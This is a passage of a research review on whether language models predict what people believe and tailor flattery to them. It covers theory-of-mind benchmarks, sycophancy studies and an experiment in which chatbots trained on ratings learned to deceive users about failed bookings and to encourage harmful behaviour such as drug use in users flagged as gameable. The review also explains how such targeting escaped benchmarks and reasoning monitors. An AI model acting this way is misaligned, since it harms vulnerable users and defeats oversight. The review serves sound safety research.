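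You et al. calculated the effective order of the deepest questions in three older benchmarks. In ToMi and ExploreToM, which go up to two layers of belief, only 36.2% and 6.6% of these questions, respectively, depended on two events. In Hi-ToM, which goes up to four layers, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions (2.5%) depended on four events. For 85% of those 120 questions, the right answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location. A high score on Hi-ToM is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow four layers of belief.

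The paper's own benchmark, HopToM, contains 1,000 questions whose effective order equals the number of layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models answered directly.

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
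| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average of the four models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

GPT-6 Sol did at least as well as people at every depth, but the models had an advantage. They had the whole story available while answering, whereas the 20 participants couldn't reread it, so the questions also tested the participants' memory. Each participant read only three stories, so each figure in the bottom row is based on 60 answers.

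Even these questions allow a shortcut. In the cake example, Dan also thinks the cake is in the fridge, so a model that tracked only Dan's belief would get the answer right. You et al. checked for such shortcuts in two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On questions with two or more layers, the models were right 64% and 56% of the time when a shortcut gave the correct answer, and 10% of the time when none did.

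The models did much better when they could reason before answering. On the prose half of the benchmark, telling them to think step by step raised their average across all depths from about 40% to 55%. With extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it replies, they averaged 60.5% on four-layer questions.

The researchers also built a solver called HopTrace. The model lists the events in the story, noting who saw each one and who knew those people had seen it, and an ordinary computer program works out the answer from the list. This raised the average on prose stories to 76.6%, and with extended thinking the solver reached 83.2% on four-layer questions. When the researchers gave the program correct lists for 90 sampled questions, it answered all of them correctly, so the solver's errors on those questions came from the model's lists.

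The answer format also made a large difference for one model. On the prose stories, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 34.0% of the time when answering in its own words and 92.4% when choosing among seven options. GPT-6 Sol's score barely changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was slightly lower with the options.

### Keeping track of who knows what

Long stories are also hard because the model has to keep track of who was where. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model translate each story into a list of simple actions, such as opening a cupboard or telling somebody something. A program then worked out the state of the world after each action and gave the result back to the model. With this help, GPT-4o's score rose from 61.4% to 88.3% on a test about household activities, where people score 82.5%. On a test with several characters, it rose from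 41.8% to 88.8%, compared with 93.5% for people.

Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mainly test reading and record-keeping. That conclusion depends partly on how theory of mind is defined, because their program also tracks what each character has seen and heard, which many psychologists would count as part of theory of mind. They then examined 40 of the remaining errors and found that in 27 the record was right but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one case, Karen opened a microwave, saw some chips and left them there, and the model concluded that she had been looking for chips.

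Models can also answer questions about a story correctly while misidentifying what its characters believe. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list every character's beliefs and compared the results with reference lists containing more than 22,000 items in total. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and mistaken beliefs, but it answered 80.7% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Some models answered every question about a story correctly while listing a character as knowing about an event that happened while she was absent.

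The 61.6 score is not very reliable, because another AI model wrote the reference lists and replacing the model that did the marking raised scores by 14 to 19 points. The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same after the change. It differed from their ranking on ordinary questions, where Gemma 3 27B, which was second at listing beliefs, came last of nine.

### Knowing what someone believes and acting on it

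*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses very short stories to test whether models apply what they know about other people. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside and walks to the supermarket cashier. The researchers asked models whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, after telling them that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50% on average.

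GPT-5 correctly answered 98.5% of questions about what the characters in a story know, 64.4% about what they will do and 40.0% about whether they acted reasonably. Guessing would score about 50%, so the last result suggests a consistent mistake: the model judges characters as though they knew what the reader knows. The best model at predicting behaviour, o1-preview, scored 84.1% on those questions but only 59.5% on whether the behaviour was reasonable.

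Models scored much higher when reminded of their own answers about what a character knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour questions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment questions. Telling models to think step by step helped less, because their reasoning could leave out what the character knew. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned carefully about the danger and predicted that her neighbour would keep away, although the neighbour could not have known about the snake.

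*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the gap again in small open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B was right 99.4% of the time about what characters knew and 28.9% of the time about what they would do. A reminder raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model a worked example also improved its predictions of behaviour, but lowered the accuracy of its judgments from 26.2% to 14.0%.

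The size of the gap varies widely between tests. Gu and colleagues had found a gap of 49.6 points (88.1% versus 38.5%) for the same model on the same stories. On OpenToM, another benchmark that Saxena and colleagues used, the gap was at most 8.5 points.

Predicting what Mary will do is still only a prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to them. They measure the literal kind by how often the predictions are wrong. For the functional kind they use regret, the reward that a player misses by not making the best response:

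regret = Σ (r*_t − r_t)

Here r_t is the reward in round t, and r*_t is what the best possible player would have received.

In one test, Llama 2 70B Chat played rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move 100 times in a row. A win scored one point and a loss minus one, so random play would average one point per round less than perfect play. The model predicted the opponent's move correctly 92.1% of the time, and acting on those predictions would have left it only 0.12 points per round below perfect play. Its actual moves left it 0.86 points below, almost as bad as random play.

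These models are old, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still discusses the problem, calling it the "knowing-doing gap". *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses four games to measure functional theory of mind. One of them, Text-Dixit, tests how well a model can predict a partner's confidence in identifying a target from a clue. This is closer to predicting a rating than a story about a cake is, because the model must predict how someone will respond to a particular piece of text.

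### What pleasing a rater requires

Predicting a rater's verdict is usually close to a one-layer question. To guess whether a nervous student will welcome a correction, a chatbot has to predict the reaction of one person, whose messages are already in the prompt. It doesn't have to keep track of absent characters or moved objects. With step-by-step prompting, the four models averaged 90.3% on one-layer questions about HopToM's prose stories. Their 20.0% score on four-layer questions is therefore little reassurance about rater-pleasing.

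Concealment can require more layers of reasoning about beliefs than flattery does. To lie about a failed booking, a chatbot needs to recognise that the user can't see the error, which is still one layer. To avoid suspicion afterwards, it may have to predict what an auditor believes the chatbot knew, which is two. Models are weaker at two layers, averaging 62.0% on the same stories even when they reason step by step. OmniToM also found them unreliable at sorting private knowledge from shared knowledge, with accuracy between 56% and 75%. Current models may therefore be better at flattering people than at hiding what they have done.

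A better reason for doubt is that a model could recognise that a user wants reassurance and still fail to use this in its answer. But training on ratings rewards the answer itself, so it can correct this failure directly. As Riemer and colleagues note, adapting well to someone doesn't require an explicit model of that person. In their experiment, instruction-trained Llama 2 models tended to predict the opponent slightly worse than the versions without that training but play slightly better, although the differences in play were small compared with the uncertainty. If training on ratings has a similar effect, a chatbot could get better at pleasing raters without improving on story tests.

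*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) describes a way to tell such strategies apart, using a game in which one player decides whether to work and the other whether to inspect. The simplest player repeats whichever choices were recently rewarded. A more sophisticated one predicts the opponent's next move from past moves, and the most sophisticated also accounts for how its own choices will change the opponent's expectations. Fitting a mathematical model of each strategy to a player's choices shows which strategy best explains them. A chatbot could use any of the three strategies to please raters, but the simplest requires no theory of mind.

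A high score on a story benchmark is also weak evidence that a model can target individuals, because benchmark designers remove questions that people disagree about. Gu and colleagues kept only stories that all three annotators judged valid in every respect, which left 1,147 of 3,600. Tong and colleagues revised or discarded questions when annotators' answers conflicted with the expected ones. This filtering makes sense for a test that needs right answers, but targeted rater-pleasing depends on differences between people.

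Trott and colleagues come closer to testing how well models predict real people's responses. They compared each model's probabilities with the answers that 613 people had given to the same stories, and the best model accounted for 26% of the variation. But they first averaged people's answers to each story, so the figure measures how well a model predicts the typical response, not how well it distinguishes one person from another.

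A test of individual prediction would give a model some of a person's messages and two possible answers, and ask which answer that person rated higher. If 70% of people prefer the gentler answer, a model that always picks it is right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the individual. Accuracy on the other 30%, all of whom that rule gets wrong, is more revealing, as long as the model also remains accurate on the majority.

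## Do models answer differently depending on who asks?

A direct way to look for targeting is to ask a finished model the same question several times, changing only what the prompt reveals about the person asking. Perez, Ringer and colleagues did this in 2022, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by putting a short invented biography before each question. The models' political answers shifted towards the views the biography implied, and larger models shifted more. Models also answered factual questions less accurately when the biography described the user as poorly educated. The education effect is more worrying for detection, because people who know less about a subject are less likely to notice a wrong answer.

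Newer tests give a mixed picture. Models respond strongly to some facts about a person and barely at all to others.

### Opinions matter more than expertise

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven small open models on multiple-choice exam questions. When the prompt contained a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Rates for individual models ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some of the models, such as Pythia and OPT, were not trained with RLHF, so a model can develop this tendency without training on ratings.

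The user's claimed expertise made almost no difference to how often models agreed. No model's rate of agreement varied by more than 4.4% between users who claimed to be beginners, intermediates or experts in the subject. The wording of the claim had a larger effect. Models agreed more often with an expert who wrote "I believe" than with the same expert described in the third person, and the difference averaged 13.6% across all levels of expertise.

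To find out why expertise mattered so little, the researchers looked inside Llama 3.1 8B. The model processes a prompt in 32 layers, each of which turns the text into a long list of numbers. In the last layer, the average lists for intermediate and advanced users were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.997 (1 means that two lists point in the same direction). The similarity between beginners and advanced users was lower, at 0.903. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't encode expertise, but 0.903 leaves room for some difference, so it may be safer to conclude that the model makes little use of expertise. The user's opinion had a clear effect, and from about layer 19 the model favored the user's answer over the correct one.

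These results are compatible with the earlier finding about education. Perez and colleagues measured how accurate the answers were for different users, while Wang and colleagues measured how often models gave in to a stated opinion. Giving in to any opinion, whoever holds it, requires very little theory of mind. It is also easy to detect, because an auditor can use any wrong opinion as a test.

### Praise that hardly varies

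Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, studied flattery of a more obvious kind. Their measure, SyPr, compares the praise in an answer with the praise that the user's contribution deserved. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves some, and an engineer who solves the same sum deserves much less. If q is the quality of the contribution and e is the quality expected from that user, both between 0 and 1, the deserved praise is

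W = α / (1 + e^−(b + k(q − e)))

where the e raised to a power is the usual mathematical constant. The excess is max(0, P − W), where P is the praise the model gave. The researchers calculate this separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, then add up the three with different weights. They fitted the constants to their own judgments of which answers praised too much. On answers held back from the fitting, the measure ranked an excessive answer above an acceptable one 92% of the time. Against the judgments of two experienced schoolteachers, the figure was 84%.

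The table shows the percentage of answers with undue praise, overall and for two versions of the prompt.

| Model | All answers | User's statement alone | With "What do you think?" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0 | 20.4 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3 | 29.1 | 35.6 |

Each version makes up half of the test, so GPT-5.4's overall rate should be about 11%, and the published 15.1% may be a mistake. The other three rates are consistent.

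Undue praise was far more common on questions without an answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it in 41.9% of answers about moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% of those about economics and 0.3% of those about chemistry. GPT-5.4 gave it in 53.9% of moral reasoning answers, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 67.7%. On questions like these, a rater would find it hardest to show that the praise was undeserved.

The amount of praise depended little on the user's ability. On reasoning tasks, Claude praised 67.7% of the least able users and about 51% of the most able, while GPT-5.4 stayed between 55.4% and 60.0% at every ability level. On moral and philosophical material, the differences largely disappeared. A model good at predicting people would presumably notice that an engineer may find praise for simple arithmetic patronising. Most of this flattery seems to vary little from user to user, so an auditor could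 find it with almost any invented user.

### Profiles and memory

User profiles provide better evidence of targeting. Many chatbots now store facts about a user and add them to later prompts. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects 14 models. They generated 3,298 messages in which an invented user makes a claim, and counted how often a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correction.

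Adding a one-paragraph profile of the same user just before the message raised this rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different user had little effect on the rate, so an auditor who paired test questions with random profiles could miss the increase almost entirely.

The profile mattered less when it was further from the question. With 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated maths, science and coding in between, it added 3.87 points. The unrelated text alone lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so a long prompt doesn't by itself make models more agreeable. Personal conversations without a profile raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different user. Part of the effect may therefore come from a personal tone rather than from what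 the model learns about the user.

The models also responded to whether the user seemed open to disagreement, a cue that matters a great deal for rater-pleasing. When given no user profile, they wrongly went along with 34.2% of messages from the least open users and 14.0% of messages from the most open. The two groups sent different messages, so other differences between the messages may explain part of the gap. Ratings could teach a model to use this cue. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found, in three large sets of human ratings, a stronger preference for validating answers when the user seemed closed to disagreement.

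Invented profiles are tidier than real ones. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real conversations from 38 American students who used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adding either a student's conversations or a memory profile based on them. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

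Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time without information about the student, and adding a memory profile raised this by 45 percentage points. The profile raised the rate by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Adding the full conversations instead raised the rate by only 12 points for Gemini, 2 for Claude and 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which the researchers suggest may have mattered more than the information about the student. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 15 points even when the added conversations had nothing to do with any student. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a test of three memory systems, also reports that memory may increase sycophancy.

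Jain and colleagues also tested whether understanding a user better makes a model more sycophantic. They asked GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to guess each student's politics and personality, and the students rated the guesses. The models then explained political issues with and without access to the student's conversations. Access made no significant difference on average. But when a model guessed a student's politics accurately, its explanations moved towards that student's views by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude's for 45%.

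This is some of the most direct evidence that models which understand people better also mirror them more, but it is limited. The same students rated both the guesses and the explanations, and an explanation that suits someone's politics can still be accurate. For personal advice, Jain and colleagues found no significant link between how well a model understood a student's personality and how often it sided with that student.

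### When models misjudge what people want

A model can also flatter people because it misunderstands them. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what the writer of each prompt probably wanted. For prompts about personal problems, the most common two-word phrase in the replies was "seeking validation".

The researchers then looked for patterns in the internal activity of Llama models that matched these assumptions, and strengthened or weakened them while the model wrote its answer. Answers became more validating when the researchers strengthened the pattern for a user wanting emotional support, and less validating when they weakened it. The patterns might partly reflect the wording of prompts rather than an assumption about the user. The same method had only small effects on factual sycophancy, where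 a model endorses a user's false claim.

The models' assumptions about chatbot users were often wrong. Cheng and colleagues showed people messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance. When the message was for another person, 94% of responses said the writer mainly wanted comfort or reassurance. When participants imagined sending the message to an AI, only 58% said they would mainly expect comfort or reassurance, and the rest expected information. Models rated the writers as strongly seeking validation, which fits conversations between people better than conversations with a chatbot.

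A model that understood this difference might flatter people less. But if people give high ratings to reassurance they say they don't expect, training on those ratings would still favour flattery.

### When the model knows who will judge

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) told models explicitly about their judge. They first asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and kept 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same when the wording changed. Each model then had to persuade a judge of whichever side it chose. The researchers described the judge as someone who would probably disagree with the model's original view. For example, they told a model that had put duty above retribution that its judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice.

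The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but they rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge. This shows that they can use a description of a judge to choose what to say. However, they were told to persuade, so the result doesn't show that they would do the same when simply asked for their opinion.

Switching views may not have helped the debaters. The actual judge was another language model, told to be objective and not to play the character described to them. The debaters persuaded it more often when they defended their original views. A model that tailors its answer to a false description of its rater can get a lower rating than one that ignores the description.

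### Being kind and seeming kind

Changing the user shows whether a model's answer changes, but not which values the model is trading off. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao et al., 2025) estimates these trade-offs with a mathematical model of polite speech that psychologists developed for people. In a typical story, a speaker privately gives a friend's cake one star out of five and must choose one of eight descriptions, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

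The mathematical model has theory of mind built into it, in four steps:

1. A literal listener takes a description at face value and estimates the number of stars.
2. A simple speaker predicts that listener's reaction. The speaker gives a weight of φ to conveying the true number of stars and 1 − φ to making the listener expect a high one.
3. A more thoughtful listener knows that speakers do this, and estimates both the number of stars and φ. In other words, this listener considers whether the speaker is being frank or kind.
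4. The full speaker predicts what the thoughtful listener will conclude, and chooses a description accordingly.

The full speaker's utility for description u, when the true number of stars is s, is

U = ω_inf × log P(s | u) + ω_soc × E[s | u] + ω_pre × log P(φ | u)

where the probabilities and the expected number of stars are the thoughtful listener's. The first term rewards informing the listener, and the second rewards making the listener think the cake was good. The third rewards appearing to have a particular balance, φ, between frankness and kindness. The speaker chooses each description with probability proportional to e^(αU), so a larger α means that the speaker picks the best description more consistently.

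Murthy and colleagues estimated φ and the three weights from language models' choices. They expected a sycophantic model to prioritize seeming kind over being kind or informative. This would appear as a low φ and a high ω_pre, with low weights on informing the listener and on making the listener feel good.

Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI showed this sycophantic pattern when the prompt told them to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback, but not by default. Their default choices leaned towards information, and versions that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than those that didn't. But when the prompt asked for kindness, a small amount of reasoning made the sycophantic pattern stronger.

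The weights only summarise a model's choices, and a language model could make the same choices by imitating polite people, without predicting what any listener will think. The experiment also varied the speaker's goal but not the listener, so it doesn't measure whether models tailor their answers to the listener. Researchers could measure this by fitting the weights separately for different listeners, such as a nervous beginner and a professional baker.

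### Evidence or approval?

Many of these results have another explanation, which is that a user's statement is evidence about the answer as well as a hint about what the user would like to hear. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the answer is A rather than B, and someone who is right 60% of the time on such questions says B. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of A fall from 9:1 to 6:1, so the model should still answer A. If the person is right 95% of the time, the odds fall to about 1:2, and the model should switch to B. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research showing that models move further towards users' beliefs than Bayes' rule justifies.

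In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that factual sycophancy is mostly a failure to weigh evidence properly, not an attempt to win approval. They took factual questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models accepted the claim more often from the user than from an unnamed third party, but far more often still from an apparently credible source, such as a textbook. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. The user's own expertise had little effect on the models that Wang and colleagues tested, but those models were much smaller and older.

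A model that follows a textbook over a user could still be seeking the user's approval, so the researchers also changed who would see the answer. One prompt said the user would see it and could respond, while the other said only a private grader would see it. Both said the score depended only on factual accuracy. If a model agreed with users to win their approval, it should have agreed less when they couldn't see the answer. But the user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions. The researchers also checked that the models understood who would see the answer and could use this in a separate task where it affected their points.

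This is good evidence against one kind of targeting, in which a model agrees with users only when they are watching. The agreement could still be rater-pleasing, however. Training could have rewarded agreement so often that it became a habit, which the model would follow whoever was watching. That habit wouldn't depend on what the model infers about the current rater.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also looked for a shared mechanism in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Billions of learned numbers, called weights, determine each model's answers. The researchers set to zero the 1,000 weights in each model that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. When the researchers chose 1,000 weights using only examples of models following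 reliable sources, about a third were the same as in the first set.

A model can score well on a sycophancy test by resisting suggestions in general, including correct ones. Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestions 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. It also followed suggestions from a more credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and some of those suggestions were correct. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that disabling certain attention heads, components that carry information between parts of a text, greatly reduced sycophancy with little loss of factual accuracy. Tests of such a fix also need to check whether the model still accepts good corrections.

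The evidence explanation is more convincing for factual questions than for praise and personal advice, where a user who wants reassurance has given little evidence of deserving it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also found no consistent sign that sycophancy in praise and advice shares a mechanism with factual sycophancy. Their models answered with a single letter, which left no room for a flattering tone. Repeating the audience test with requests for advice would show whether models become more candid when the person asking can't see the answer.

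## Training on simulated users who can be misled

To find out whether a model learns from ratings to treat people differently, researchers have to train one on ratings from different kinds of people and see what it learns, because tests on a finished model can't show this. Williams and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2024, with simulated users and models that are small by today's standards. It is still the most direct test of whether training produces targeted rater-pleasing.

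### The training loop

Most of the runs started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot talked to simulated users, starting each conversation from a new situation.
2. Another language model played the user and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and discarded the rest.
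4. They updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that makes answers labelled good more likely and answers labelled bad less likely.

The researchers repeated the loop until the ratings stopped rising. KTO suits user feedback because it works with ratings of single answers. The choice of method probably matters little, since in early runs they trained the chatbot to imitate its best-rated conversations and got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

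Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 opening situations, spread over four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users describe a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- In advice conversations, users are unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skip a dose of medicine after an organ transplant. Those who go ahead enjoy it, and their good mood can raise later ratings.
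- In political conversations, users ask about an issue in words that hint at their ideology, and they prefer answers that share it.

At first, every user was gameable, and the chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all four settings within a few rounds. It encouraged addictions, invented bookings, left out the risks of bad ideas and agreed with extreme political views. Three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful. Those runs tested whether the behaviour would appear in other models, so they don't show whether larger models are better at telling users apart.

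### When only 2% of users are gameable

Most people who ask a therapist about their gambling presumably don't want encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. The chatbot received a profile of each user, as if from its memory of earlier conversations, which hinted at whether the user was gullible or independent.

The model that played the user had separate instructions for the two groups. In conversations about overspending, for example, the instructions said that gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision, and that the others wanted it to tell them not to overspend. The chatbot never saw these instructions, so it had to learn from the ratings which profiles went with which preference.

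The chatbot succeeded even when only 2% of users were gameable, encouraging those users' harmful wishes and behaving well with the rest. The table shows the average rating, out of 10, that each group gave to three versions of the chatbot.

| Chatbot | Gameable users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |

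Training on gameable users alone produced a chatbot that other users strongly disliked, but both groups preferred the chatbot trained on the mixture to the original. By these figures, the average rating in a population with 2% gameable users rose by about 0.4 points, and roughly nine-tenths of that rise came from users who wanted good advice. A developer who tracked only the average rating would have seen a real improvement and no sign of the harm. But the targeting was incomplete, because gameable users' ratings rose only about half as much as when all users were gameable.

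Two versions of a user called Mateo illustrate the difference. Mateo is a 35-year-old restaurant owner who has shouted at his sous-chef over a small mistake and snapped at his wife. He wants to manage his anger before he loses everything. Both versions have the same history and send the same message, but their profiles differ in two character traits.

One version of Mateo, a simulated user, is receptive to feedback about his anger and willing to explore its causes. The chatbot praises his courage in admitting the harm he is doing and asks what might be causing his need for control. The other version is susceptible to the chatbot's suggestions and believes its advice is infallible. The same chatbot tells him that his staff and family are weak and incompetent, that he should yell at them more often, and that his wife should be more submissive.

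The researchers built this pair for illustration, and users in training differed in many more ways. But the second Mateo had asked for help with his anger, so the chatbot seems to have responded to the two traits in his profile rather than to his message. A simpler test of a similarly trained chatbot gave a similar result. When asked whether to try methamphetamine, the chatbot advised strongly against it, but it recommended the drug when the researchers added only the traits of a gameable user.

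Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but this one arose by accident from ordinary training on ratings.

### How much understanding the cues required

The 2% result doesn't show that the chatbot worked out what gullible people want, because the chatbot may only have learned that certain phrases in a profile go with high ratings for encouragement. The gameable users also weren't gullible in how they rated, since they consistently rewarded encouragement and nothing else.

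A follow-up experiment makes this explanation more likely. The researchers replaced the revealing traits with favourite colours, so that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue; one gameable user, for example, wore a lucky red armband during matches. The chatbot still learned to target the gameable users, even though a red armband doesn't suggest that its owner wants encouragement to drink. It learned faster than it had from the gullible profiles, perhaps because the word "gullible" had initially made it more careful.

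Three other follow-ups removed the profile, leaving the chatbot only the conversation to go on. In the easy version, the two groups wrote noticeably different opening messages, and the chatbot learned quickly. In the hard version, the differences were subtle. For example, one user has a system for winning the lottery and asks whether it is worth trying for a few weeks, while another is thinking of going to the casino for a few hours and asks what harm one more game could do. Few human readers would guess that the lottery player is gameable and the casino visitor isn't.

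With only one message to go on, the chatbot struggled to tell such users apart. A second turn helped because the users' replies revealed more about them. In the last version, both groups sent identical opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. It still learned the harmful behaviour but often misjudged which users wanted it.

In these two harder versions, about 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with other users. Because half of the users were gameable, nearly four-fifths of the harmful conversations were with people who would reward the harmful behavior. If only 2% of users had been gameable and the rate of harm in each group had stayed the same, that share would have been about 7%. Most of the harmful answers would then have earned low ratings, and training would have discouraged them.

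The 2% result therefore depends on obvious cues, and the results with subtle cues depend on gameable users being common. No run combined rare gameable users with subtle cues, the case where better theory of mind should matter most. A model that could tell the lottery player from the casino visitor might find a small group of gameable users that Llama 3 8B would miss.

### Why the benchmark scores barely moved

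Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots on three public tests. The first measures how much a chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user hints at an answer. The second measures how much its comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of maths change when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The third measures how often at least one of the chatbot's 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three.

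| Training | Quiz hints | Comments on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The therapy chatbot trained only on gameable users scored worse than the original on two of the tests. With 2% gameable users, this difference disappeared. To see why, suppose that a share p of the test prompts contains the cue that sets off the behaviour. If the chatbot scores s₀ on prompts without the cue and s₁ on prompts with it, then

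average = (1 − p) × s₀ + p × s₁

These tests don't include profiles of gullible users, so p is zero and the behaviour has no effect on the average. Even if 2% of the prompts contained such a profile, and the chatbot went from never failing on them to always failing, the average would rise by only 0.02. The 2% chatbot's toxicity score fell by the same amount.

However, targeting is only part of the explanation. The booking chatbot deceived users without targeting particular ones, but its three scores were identical before and after training. Quiz questions don't involve a failed booking that the chatbot could hide. An auditor can therefore miss even a behaviour that doesn't depend on the user, because the test doesn't create the situation in which it occurs.

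Targeting also seems to have removed a side effect that might have alerted an auditor. The therapy chatbot trained only on gameable users also became more agreeable about politics, and its ratings from simulated users in the political setting rose from 6.8 to 9.6. The 2% chatbot's ratings there were 6.6, close to the 6.8 before training.

Language models that read the actual therapy conversations could tell harmful answers from harmless ones. This check can work for overt harm, but it requires conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer has. An outside auditor would have to guess the cue, and would be unlikely to guess red armbands.

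Another way to detect targeting is to read the chatbot's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues told a therapy chatbot trained with 10% gameable users to plan each answer in a private scratchpad and repeatedly ask itself why it had its goals. Sometimes it wrote that it would encourage a user's drug use because the user depended on its guidance. Far more often, it argued that the harmful answer was good for the user.

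In one extreme test, the profile stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The chatbot still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, in one case after reasoning that the doctors were wrong. A monitor that searched the reasoning for an intention to manipulate would miss most such cases, though one that compared the reasoning with the profile might catch more of them. The researchers also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

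### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the behaviour. They first mixed examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved all three benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than the original even though it still encouraged users' harmful wishes.

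The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each update. One version of the judge simply answered whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful, and another applied a long list of principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. In a fourth version, the researchers used the rejected conversations as examples of bad answers instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best and none solved the problem.

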